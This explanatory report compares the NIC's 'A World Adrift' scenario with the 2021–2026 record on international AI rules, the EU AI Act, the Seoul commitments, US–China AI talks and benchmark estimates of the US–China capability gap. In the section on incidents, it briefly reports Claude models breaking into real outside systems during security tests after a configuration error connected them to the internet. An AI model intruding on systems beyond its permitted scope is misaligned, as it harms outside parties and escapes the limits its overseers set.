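# The "A World Adrift" scenario in Global Trends 2040, compared with the record on AI rules and the US–China AI balance

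## What the 2021 scenario says

"A World Adrift" is one of five scenarios for 2040 in *Global Trends 2040* (2021), a report by the US National Intelligence Council (NIC). The NIC does long-range analysis under the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies. In the scenario, major powers largely ignore international rules, rich democracies stagnate, and China is the leading state but does not dominate the world.

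The scenario's two pages contain no mention of artificial intelligence (AI) and no claim that China is ahead in technology. The NIC discusses AI rules in other chapters and in a companion paper, where its statements are more cautious than a forecast that the rules will go unenforced.

### The series and its five scenarios

The NIC has published a Global Trends report about every four years since 1997, to give policymakers a framework early in each presidential administration. The seventh edition is dated March 2021 but was released publicly on April 8, according to Patrick in *The U.S. Intelligence Community’s Harrowing Take on Our Possible Futures*. The NIC consulted widely outside government, but according to the foreword, the report is the NIC's own view, not US policy or the coordinated position of the intelligence agencies.

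Global Trends 2040 has three stages. It starts with demographics, the environment, economics and technology, where it considers the data good enough for reasonably confident projections. It then examines how societies, states and the international system might respond, which is less certain because it depends on human choices. Finally, it presents scenarios, each describing one possible future without giving it a probability.

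The National Intelligence Council's *Scenarios for 2040* explains that three questions shaped the scenarios: how severe the coming global challenges are, how states and other actors engage with the world, and what states prioritize. The council does not set out which answers lead to which scenario, so readers cannot retrace the steps.

Global Trends 2040 has four other scenarios. In "Renaissance of Democracies", the United States and its allies lead a revival of open societies, helped by rapid technological progress. In "Competitive Coexistence", the United States and China trade heavily while competing for influence and technological dominance. In "Separate Silos", the world is divided into self-sufficient economic and security blocs, most of them behind their own internet barriers. In "Tragedy and Mobilization", a global food catastrophe leads the European Union and China to head a coalition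 for sweeping environmental reform.

### From the pandemic to 2040

In *A World Adrift*, a slow vaccine rollout prolongs the COVID-19 pandemic, and many advanced and emerging economies never fully recover. By the late 2020s, high debt, the cost of caring for aging populations and repeated climate events strain government budgets, leaving less for education, infrastructure and scientific research. Hardship deepens social divisions. Governments, mainly in democracies, alternate between deadlock and abrupt policy changes, and the uncertainty deters investors. North America and Europe enter a period of slow growth that many people in the scenario compare to Japan's "lost decade" of the 1990s. Developing countries stagnate too. Some turn to China, and several states fail, particularly in Africa and the Middle East.

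China has many of the same problems but copes better. The NIC attributes this to stronger social cohesion and trust, direction from a central authority, a record of delivering jobs and services, and a political system that represses competing voices. Chinese growth is slower than in the boom years, but domestic demand keeps it high enough for China to become the world's largest economy by 2030. The NIC does not specify a measure, but it probably means size at market exchange rates, since China's economy was already larger than the US economy before 2021 when adjusted for price differences.

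China has overtaken the United States but chooses not to replace it as global leader. Its government concentrates on threats at home and around its borders and is wary of leading outside its region. Other governments profit from the Chinese market and accept Chinese help with surveillance and security systems, but few want to live under a China-led order. Japan and South Korea pursue more independent military programs and even nuclear weapons, partly because they doubt that the United States will protect them.

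In the scenario, China's position in Asia is "unassailable" by 2035, especially once it has used economic and military pressure to compel Taiwan's government to enter talks on unification. The scenario does not describe an invasion, and the NIC leaves the outcome of the talks open. In the report's chapter on international affairs, the NIC makes an even weaker claim, that China's leaders almost certainly *expect* Taiwan to move closer to unification by 2040, possibly under sustained coercion.

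In the scenario, the world of 2040 is disordered mostly because no country leads it. China lacks both the will and the military strength to lead globally, and the Western democracies are too divided. Problems such as climate change and instability in poorer countries go largely unaddressed, and weaker rules leave the world more exposed to hackers, terrorists and criminal groups.

### Technology in the scenario

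Technology plays a small part in the scenario. China promotes its industries and sets "technology standards that advanced its development goals". A technical standard is an agreed specification for how a technology works, such as the interface through which two devices communicate. Elsewhere in the report, the NIC explains that states compete over standards because they affect which technologies reach the market, and so which producers gain an advantage. The United States and its allies had long dominated the bodies that write standards, and by 2021 China was pushing hard for a bigger role. But a country can gain influence over standards without having the best products, and the scenario's sentence describes China's aims at least as much as its success.

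The scenario's other claims about technology are vaguer. Regional powers and nonstate actors, including corporations, gain influence over "cyber, space, and other technologies", though none has the power to dominate the system. Technology also "fails to provide solutions", but the NIC does not specify to which problems. The phrase seems to refer to shared problems such as climate change and disease, because a few lines later some states and companies are finding new ways to improve health and worker productivity. So invention continues, and the failure seems to be in using technology collectively.

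"Renaissance of Democracies" is the one scenario of the five that names a leader in AI. By the mid-2030s, the United States and its allies in Europe and Asia are the established leaders in several technologies, including AI and robotics. Democracies jointly set international standards to limit the harms of technology, including disinformation. Repression in China and Russia drives away talent, and by 2029 China is stuck at a middle level of income.

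The National Intelligence Council (NIC) also does not pick a winner in its general assessment. According to the report's *Technology* chapter, state-led economies may be better at concentrating resources, including data, while open economies may benefit from more creativity and competition. The NIC writes that countries able to invest in AI early gain a disproportionate advantage, and it considers it unclear whether and when machines will match human understanding in general.

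### Where the NIC discusses AI rules

The NIC discusses AI rules in its chapter on the international system, where a table on page 101 sorts international norms by their prospects. Norms are shared expectations about appropriate behavior, whether or not states write them into binding law. The table lists AI among norms "in early development", together with biotechnology, cyber conflict and access to the Arctic. The NIC says norms in this group are neither formally codified nor widely agreed, and that future agreement is unclear.

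"A World Adrift" is awkward to apply to AI because it describes states that stop following rules they already have. In 2021 there were hardly any international AI rules to abandon, and most of the agreements states have made on AI came after the report. A world that never agrees on AI rules would also look adrift, but the scenario's wording closely fits only a world that agrees on rules and then ignores them.

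In a passage about arms control on page 106, the NIC gives three reasons why countries may struggle to agree on limits to the disruptive or military aspects of AI. Governments differ over definitions, which makes it hard for a treaty to specify what it restricts. The technology has dual uses, so a limit on a military application can also restrict a commercial one. Governments also rely on companies, often international ones, to develop new systems, so the parties to an agreement don't build the systems it covers.

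In the same passage, the NIC wrote that incentives for rules and enforcement could emerge over time, especially if crises reveal the risks and costs of unrestrained arms development. Enforcement here means checking whether a rule is followed and penalizing those who break it. A few pages earlier, the NIC also wrote that new norms might gain momentum if states come to fear unilateral action, or if powerful nonstate actors back guidelines for emerging technologies. The NIC therefore did not flatly predict that AI rules would fail.

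The National Intelligence Council's *US-Backed International Norms Increasingly Contested* (2021), published seven months later, gives a fuller account of enforcement over the following decade, to about 2031. The NIC had prepared the paper as an input to the main report. It expected more states to comply selectively, because shrinking consensus among the major powers makes violations harder to condemn or punish and norms less risky to ignore. It also expected more actors to be able to block rivals' proposals or undercut enforcement. The NIC cited scholars who argue that norms decay more from the international community's failure to condemn a violation than from the violation itself.

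AI comes up only a few times in the paper. Eroding consensus would make it harder to minimize AI's risks, and technologies outside any framework of norms could make governments more likely to act preemptively. Nonstate actors and a handful of innovative economies would probably gain influence over norms for emerging technologies, because most states cannot regulate as fast as technology develops, but they would probably still have limited ability to enforce compliance. The NIC made a partial exception for large multinational corporations, which can, for instance, punish users who break their terms of service. It also expected major powers to keep cooperating where both sides benefit, which makes the paper's outlook less bleak than that of "A World Adrift".

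### Can a scenario be wrong?

In *Trending Upward*, an article for *Foreign Policy*, Horowitz and Tetlock (2012), both professors at the University of Pennsylvania, criticized earlier reports in the series. The 1997 edition had predicted that North Korea would be transformed within 15 years and that military tension on the peninsula would end. Later editions hedged more. *Global Trends 2025* used "could" 220 times, and readers may take "could" to mean anything from a tiny chance to better than even odds. Horowitz and Tetlock argued that unless the NIC gave at least rough ranges of probability, nobody could evaluate its accuracy, and its analysts could not learn from their mistakes.

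Research shows that the more scenarios people imagine, the more likely each one seems. The probabilities they assign should add up to no more than 100%, but totals closer to 200% than to 100% are not unusual. Horowitz and Tetlock wanted the NIC to keep using scenarios but attach signposts, meaning observable events that would show whether the world was moving toward or away from a given scenario.

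Their evidence that numbers help came from a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence community. In its first year, the best combination of methods was roughly 60% more accurate than the simple average of the crowd. Both men disclosed that they had belonged to that year's winning team. A larger problem is that the tournament's longest questions covered only about two years, and both men conceded that 15 to 20 years may be too far ahead for any method.

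They also thought the reports tended to treat the conventional wisdom of the day as a guide to the future. For example, an edition written at the end of the 1990s boom predicted that the world economy of 2015 would grow as fast as it had in the 1960s (Washington Times, 2012). Wirtz and George, in *Assessing Futures Intelligence*, later found several analytical biases in *Global Trends 2025*. "A World Adrift" looks open to the same criticism about conventional wisdom, because its chain of events begins with a slow vaccine rollout and polarized democracies, both prominent worries while the NIC was finishing the report.

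*Can't stop thinking about tomorrow…* (2012), a reply on the academic blog Duck of Minerva, disputed that accuracy was the right test. It pointed out that governments act on forecasts, which changes the future, and warned that precise-looking probabilities might give officials false confidence. The first objection is strong for warnings, which succeed when somebody prevents the event, but weaker for a forecast of the relative size of two economies in 2030, which one report is unlikely to alter.

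The NIC says its scenarios are "not intended to be predictions" and are meant to "widen the aperture", or broaden the range of futures that policymakers consider. Scenarios can serve this respectable purpose and still include odds. *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?* (Tetlock and Scoblic, 2021) describes a disagreement between scenario planners, who think the future allows only judgments of plausibility, and forecasters, who think they can calculate odds. It recommends combining the two methods. The NIC did not do so in 2021. Its five scenarios have neither probabilities nor an explicit list of signposts.

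As a result, events can neither confirm nor refute "A World Adrift" as a whole. Even a close match with events may be weak evidence for it, because the scenarios overlap. For instance, the backstory of "Competitive Coexistence", another scenario, includes an extended US–China trade war and tight investment restrictions in the 2020s. Individual claims can be checked more easily, particularly those with dates.

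### The end of the series

The same team will not produce a revised version. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced a reorganization that abolished the Strategic Futures Group, the part of the NIC that wrote the reports. Her office, ODNI, said in a fact sheet that the group had neglected its purpose and that officials had used it to push a partisan agenda. Gabbard's team had reviewed a draft of the 2025 edition and concluded that it violated professional standards of analysis to promote an agenda contrary to the president's national security priorities. The fact sheet includes no example from the draft.

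Former officials disputed this. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, denied that the reports had ever pursued a political agenda and called the attack on their authors "offensive and wrong", according to Straight Arrow News' *Gabbard eliminates Global Trends report, breaking decades-old precedent*. Others said the climate change material had become an obstacle to the administration's support for fossil fuels. Paul Pillar, in *How Tulsi Gabbard Is Censoring the Future*, credited earlier editions with foreseeing the possibility of global pandemics and increased migration. Gabbard dropped the draft instead of publishing it, so outsiders have little basis for judging the charge, and the 2021 text is still the latest in the series. It predates the general-purpose chatbots that made AI rules urgent for governments.

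### Claims that can be checked

The first ten claims below come from "A World Adrift". The last two are judgments about what is likely or possible, taken from the NIC's other writing on AI and norms.

1. Debt, aging and climate events strain government budgets and crowd out spending on education, infrastructure and research: by the late 2020s.
2. North America and Europe enter a long period of sluggish growth: no exact date, but the story places it around the late 2020s.
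3. China overtakes the United States as the world's largest economy: by 2030.
4. China promotes its own industries and sets technology standards to suit its development, without trying to build a new global order: no date.
5. Japan and South Korea pursue more independent military programs, including nuclear weapons: no date.
6. China compels Taiwan's government to enter talks on unification, and its position in Asia becomes unassailable: by 2035.
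7. Major powers largely ignore international rules and institutions: 2040.
8. China is the leading state but lacks the will and military strength to lead globally: 2040.
9. Companies and regional powers have more influence over cyber, space and other technologies, without dominating the system: 2040.
10. Technology fails to provide solutions to shared problems: 2040.
11. Countries struggle to agree on limits to AI because of definitions, dual uses and dependence on commercial developers, though crises could create incentives for rules and enforcement: within the report's horizon of 2040.
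12. Nonstate actors and a few innovative economies shape norms for emerging technologies but have limited power to enforce them: by about 2031.

It is too early to check most of the scenario's dated claims. As of December 2026, the earliest period they cover, the late 2020s, is only beginning, and the claim about the size of China's economy cannot be tested for more than three years.

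## International AI rules and their enforcement

In "A World Adrift", states ignore existing international rules. AI rules can also fall short in three milder ways: no rule exists, the rule is voluntary, or the rule is binding but nobody enforces it. A government that refuses to sign a declaration is disagreeing with it, not breaking it. Missing a voluntary deadline, as a company might, falls between disagreeing with a rule and breaking one.

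By December 2026 there were plenty of AI rules, most of them voluntary.

| Instrument | Does it bind? | United States | China | Who checks compliance | Penalties so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | No | Not a member in 2021 | Accepted | States report on themselves | None available |
| Bletchley declaration (2023) | No | Accepted | Accepted | Nobody | None available |
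| Seoul declaration (2024) | No | Accepted | Did not sign | Nobody | None available |
| Companies' Seoul commitments (2024) | No | Most leading developers | A few developers | Companies, plus outside reviewers | None available |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Yes, for states that ratify | Signed, not ratified | Did not sign | A conference of member states | None available |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Yes, for anyone selling in the EU | Covers US firms | Covers Chinese firms | European Commission and national authorities | No fine on a model developer known |
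| Paris statement (2025) | No | Refused | Accepted | Nobody | None available |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue (2025) | No | Voted against the panel's membership | Accepted | Nobody; the panel only assesses evidence | None available |
| New Delhi declaration (2026) | No | Accepted | Accepted | Nobody | None available |
| US–China understandings (2026) | No published binding text | Accepted | Accepted | Nobody named | None available |

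The United States and China both accepted the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations, but neither declaration contains an obligation that outsiders could verify. At the Paris summit, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that China and about 60 others supported.

The UNESCO recommendation, from the UN's education and culture agency, may come closest to a rule that a major power accepted and then ignored. It says governments should not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. China accepted it but runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, which partly uses AI. The example is imperfect because the recommendation has no legal force and China would dispute the description. The United States rejoined UNESCO in 2023 but is due to leave again at the end of December 2026.

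The Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, wrote the first AI treaty open to countries worldwide. The treaty requires governments to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but it exempts national security and lets each state choose how to apply the principles to private companies. The UN panel has 40 scientists and other experts who summarize evidence without prescribing policy. In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against its membership.

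### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the strongest of these instruments because it applies to foreign companies and includes fines. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and AI systems built for particular uses. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

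Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, can fine the developer of a general-purpose model. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model and order a developer to withdraw it from the EU market.

The EU AI Act's duties for new models began on August 2, 2025, but the power to impose fines began a year later. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine on a model developer seems to have become public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence about the Commission's willingness to act, because it must send a company preliminary findings and hear its response before imposing a fine. In January 2026, the Commission used an older law on online platforms to open an investigation into sexualized images made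 with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI.

EU lawmakers have also postponed other parts of the Act. Under a deal they reached in May 2026, the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit and education, moved from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the rules start in August 2028. The Commission had argued that the technical standards needed for compliance were not ready. The postponement weakens the law for now, but it does not show that companies are ignoring these rules, since they do not yet apply.

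The NIC expected the few actors that shape norms for new technologies to have limited ability to enforce them. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, though so far only in its text. Fining a large American or Chinese developer would be much better evidence that the EU can enforce its rules, partly because it would show how the developer's home government responds.

### The companies' Seoul commitments

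At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. "Frontier" models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given date. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out the thresholds above which it would consider a model's risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

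METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in a December 2025 review that twelve companies had published frameworks, all of them signatories. That means 60% of the 20 signatories had kept their promise to publish one, though some did so late. None of the twelve was Chinese.

The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. In the 2025 paper *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues at the French nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyzes, treats and governs risk. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%.

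Many of the criteria demand more than the companies promised in Seoul, so these scores do not measure compliance. But the reviewers found that companies generally failed to specify the capabilities at which they would pause development. Without such a threshold, an outsider can hardly tell whether a company has broken its promise to stop, the central commitment made in Seoul.

Reviews of frameworks are also weak evidence of how companies behave. In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking the commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and not publishing details of its safety testing until weeks later. Google replied that it was honoring its commitments, and no body had the authority to settle the dispute.

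Wang and colleagues scored the conduct of 16 companies against a different set of voluntary promises, made to the White House in 2023. The average score was 53% overall, but only 17% for protecting model parameters from theft. The researchers relied on public information, so a company that took precautions without disclosing them would have scored too low.

The companies kept their Seoul promises partially and unevenly, and those that fell short faced no formal penalty. This is closer to the selective compliance the NIC expected than to the scenario's wholesale disregard for rules. The promises have also influenced binding law. The EU's code of practice for model developers and a 2025 California law both rely on safety frameworks like those promised in Seoul.

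### The US–China summit of September 2026

The United States and China had agreed on very little about AI before 2026. Their officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

China's commerce ministry said that China and the United States held their first AI dialogue under their trade consultation mechanism shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During the visit, the two countries committed to a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits.

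The two governments' announcements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ slightly. The White House wrote that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", and the Chinese State Council wrote "in November 2026". The White House also used "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House said both sides had agreed to the term, although the Chinese text still used "AI".

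US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel as a direct way for the two sides to alert each other to serious incidents. But Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. By mid-November there was still no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

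Chinese commentary suggests that the gaps reflected a real disagreement. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么* ("What exactly did China and the US discuss on AI?", 2026) reported that the two sides had not agreed on who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. China did not want the United States to set the threshold alone.

Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a preview of the November dialogue from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed practical questions for the talks. They included which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if a country fails to report. Neither government has publicly answered the last question, which concerns enforcement.

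### Did the November dialogue meet?

On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said US and Chinese officials had discussed AI "at a technical level" but there was nothing to announce, according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026). The same day, Bessent said the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

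Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The main reported result on AI was an agreement about military decisions, which Bessent described on November 20. He said the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview, he also described a narrower agreement, that no "major military operation" should start without a human being involved. The narrower version would allow AI to make smaller military decisions alone. It also does not define involvement, which could range from planning an attack to approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds.

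Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) briefly reported a broader agreement on minimum guardrails but did not list them. At the same summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

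It is unclear whether the dialogue held a formal session of its own. Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article by Gilad Abiri from November 24, still described the next round as scheduled for November and mentioned no result. Abiri called the incident channel a good first step but said it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the governments' next talks to cover what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. No joint text, testing standard or working procedure for the channel seems to have appeared by early December. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

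### The three obstacles in 2026

The NIC's three obstacles to limits on AI were definitions, dual uses and dependence on commercial developers.

Definitions remained a problem. The United States and China announced their dialogue under different names and created an incident channel without publicly defining an incident. This allowed the two governments to agree early and leave the difficult work of definition for later, which may be useful only if the talks continue.

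AI's dual uses also remained a problem, which governments mostly avoided by separating military from civilian AI. The EU AI Act excludes military systems, and the UN panel covers only non-military AI. Rules for military AI have attracted less support from the major powers. At a conference in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 participating countries signed a declaration on military AI, and the United States and China declined. The Shenzhen understanding also avoids the problem, because it concerns who makes a decision and does not restrict any technology. Bessent said it had "nothing to do with competition", and the US government further restricted China's access to advanced chips in the same week.

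Governments' dependence on companies has become more important since 2021. Governments have nothing to pass through official channels until developers notice incidents and report them. The EU addresses this by regulating developers directly and requiring those with the most capable models to report serious incidents. This makes the third obstacle look easier to overcome than the other two, at least for a government with a large market.

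### Did incidents lead to agreement?

The NIC also wrote that crises could create incentives for rules, and several alarming incidents occurred in 2026. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

A potentially more dangerous case involved the US military. According to a CNN report recounted by Huxiu, US special operations analysts used an AI chatbot in the spring to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons components to Iran. Aircraft had taken off for a boarding operation before a senior analyst reread the report and the military called off the operation.

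CNN published the story on September 18, trade negotiators met on September 20, and the governments announced the incident channel on September 26. Huxiu pointed out this sequence but acknowledged that neither government had connected the events. The Pentagon declined to comment on the story, and China's foreign ministry said it was unfamiliar with the case.

The timing also weakens the case that these events led to the AI dialogue. According to Asia Times (2026), Reuters reported on July 21 that a dialogue was planned, nine days before Anthropic's first disclosure and two months before the ship story. Officials might have known about the ship much earlier, but none has said that it influenced them. Bessent said more generally that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". The record is therefore consistent with the NIC's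 suggestion that crises can encourage rules, but does not confirm it.

### Do weak rules help hackers?

In the scenario, weaker international rules leave the world more exposed to hackers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's November coverage. Attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models or bought illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but used familiar methods. The centre thought good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

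The rise in attacks matches the scenario, but the centre's explanation emphasized cheap tools and poor defenses and did not attribute the rise to states abandoning international rules. Hacking is already a crime in most countries, and reselling access to a model usually breaks its developer's terms of service. Better enforcement of those rules would probably help somewhat, but it would do little about open models, because their developers cannot switch off copies that people have already downloaded. The report cannot show how many attacks there would have been under stronger international rules.

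### Many partial bodies

No single body makes AI rules for everyone and enforces them, but some scholars think this is the wrong standard for judging whether governance has failed. Keohane and Victor argued in 2011 that climate policy depends on a "regime complex", a loose set of overlapping institutions, and that such a set can adapt more easily than one comprehensive treaty. Roberts and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Global AI governance* (2024) and thought it more realistic to strengthen existing bodies than to create a powerful new one.

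The Seoul commitments support this view. Companies made them voluntarily at a summit, outside reviewers exposed their weaknesses, and the EU later made similar frameworks part of how developers can comply with a binding law. Judging the commitments only by whether they included penalties would miss this effect.

International AI rules are often criticized for low participation. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by a UN advisory body, examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN and found that seven countries took part in all of them and 118 in none. Participation has widened since then, because the UN dialogue is open to every member state and nearly 90 countries and organizations endorsed the New Delhi declaration, but the most widely supported texts also have the weakest requirements.

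Overlapping bodies can also become rivals. China agreed to AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026, according to Asia Times, and it has recently founded its own international organization for AI cooperation. After the September summit, China's foreign ministry repeated that the UN should be the main channel for AI governance, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). The Trump administration rejects global regulation and prefers narrow bilateral arrangements. The case for overlapping institutions is therefore strongest where one of them can compel companies to act, as the EU can, and much weaker for military AI, where the two leading powers have only a spoken understanding and no agreed way to check it.

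## Tests of American and Chinese AI models

As of December 2026, the best public American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, probably by about six months, though reasonable estimates range from four to nine. This lead contradicts a common reading of "A World Adrift" but not the scenario itself, which never says that China leads in technology.

Published estimates of the gap vary far more than that, from "about 3%" to eight months, because testers measure different things. Some compare scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and some count users' votes. Others measure the capability lag, which is the time between a model from one country reaching a level of performance and the first model from the other country matching it.

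### Combining many benchmarks

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. A plain average would mislead, because testers rarely run every model on the same benchmarks and because some benchmarks are much harder than others. The index relies on item response theory, a method from educational testing. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a pseudonymous blogger's analysis, explains how it works. Each model has an unknown capability. Each benchmark has a difficulty, which is the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope, which is how sharply scores rise as capability rises:

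expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer then finds the values that best reproduce all the known scores. This puts models on one scale even if they took different tests. The scale is arbitrary, with GPT-5 at 150 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130.

To convert a Chinese model's score into a lag in months, analysts look up when American models reached the same score. For example, Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model from April 2026, scored 151.6. GPT-5 had scored 150 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 that November, so Kimi K2.6 was between five and eight months behind. Models appear only every few weeks or months, so the lag is always a range unless the analyst fits a trend line to each country's models and measures the gap in months between the lines.

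Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier from 2023 to about the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The 14-month gap probably reflects the unusual strength of GPT-4, which led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI.

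In a 2026 update, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had been four months behind closed models on average since January 2026. This lag is a fair proxy for the gap between China and the United States, since the strongest open-weight models in the data are Chinese and the leading closed models are American. But the same update put the average gap at 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. American scores rose in jumps, so the same gap can look like four months or eight, depending on how points are converted to months.

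The margins of error are also wide. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, the best standard OpenAI model at the time. The index is therefore better evidence of a persistent American lead across many models than of any one model's exact position.

### Users' votes

On the website Arena, users send a prompt to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings like those used in chess. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the top American model in March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, had a rating of 1,503, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI expressed the 39-point difference as 2.7% and concluded that the gap had "effectively closed".

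Under the standard rating formula, the American model's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^(−39/400)) ≈ 0.56

so users would prefer it in about 56% of comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. That is a small but real advantage.

The 2.7% is much less informative, because only differences between ratings are meaningful and the zero point is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena rating would shrink the gap to 1.6%, and subtracting 1,000 would increase it to 8.4%, but the American model would still win 56% of comparisons. Percentages of a rating also make large differences look small. In May 2023, GPT-4 was 174 points ahead of the best open-weight model, a weak early chatbot called Vicuna-13B. Stanford HAI reported this gap as 15.2%, but a 174-point lead implies that GPT-4 would win 73% of comparisons.

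Votes measure whether people like the answers to questions they actually ask, which benchmarks miss. But many everyday prompts are too easy to show which of two strong models is better, and voters may be poor judges of a difficult proof or a long program. Stanford HAI also cited research by Singh and colleagues suggesting that developers can improve their Arena rank by adapting to the site, for instance by testing several variants of a model before choosing which to publish.

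### The US government's tests

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, performed about as well as GPT-5, and estimated that it was about eight months behind leading American models.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five equally weighted domains: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were not public, so developers were very unlikely to have trained on them. CAISI's statistical method resembles Epoch AI's but is simpler, because it estimates a difficulty for each task but no slope.

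The results varied greatly between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced high school mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, semi-private) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, private) | 78% | 44% |
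| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

Overall, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. On CAISI's scale, a model that scores 400 points higher than another has ten times the odds of solving a task, so a 460-point lead means about 14 times the odds. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time. An eight-month lag can therefore mean a large difference in ability.

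The evaluation is open to several objections. CAISI belongs to a government that is competing with China, and outsiders cannot check results on private tasks. CAISI also estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a subset of the hacking tasks. The overall result depends heavily on the weighting. Hacking and abstract reasoning each had only one benchmark in this comparison, so the three tests on which DeepSeek did worst carried about half the total weight. A suite with more mathematics would have shown a smaller gap, though partly because the mathematics tests were too easy to separate the models.

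CAISI took two precautions that make deliberate bias less likely. It committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported a result favorable to DeepSeek, whose model cost less to run than a comparable small American model on five of seven benchmarks.

In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found a shorter lag of six months. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released in June, performed about as well as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. Some of the two-month improvement since the spring may come from a change in benchmarks, because the new evaluation has no abstract reasoning test, which had been one of DeepSeek's weak points. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and DeepSeek 44%, a difference well within the margin of error.

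British results are broadly similar, but they cover only hacking. The UK AI Security Institute found that two recent Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, according to the newsletter *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The gap was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model must carry out a long series of steps.

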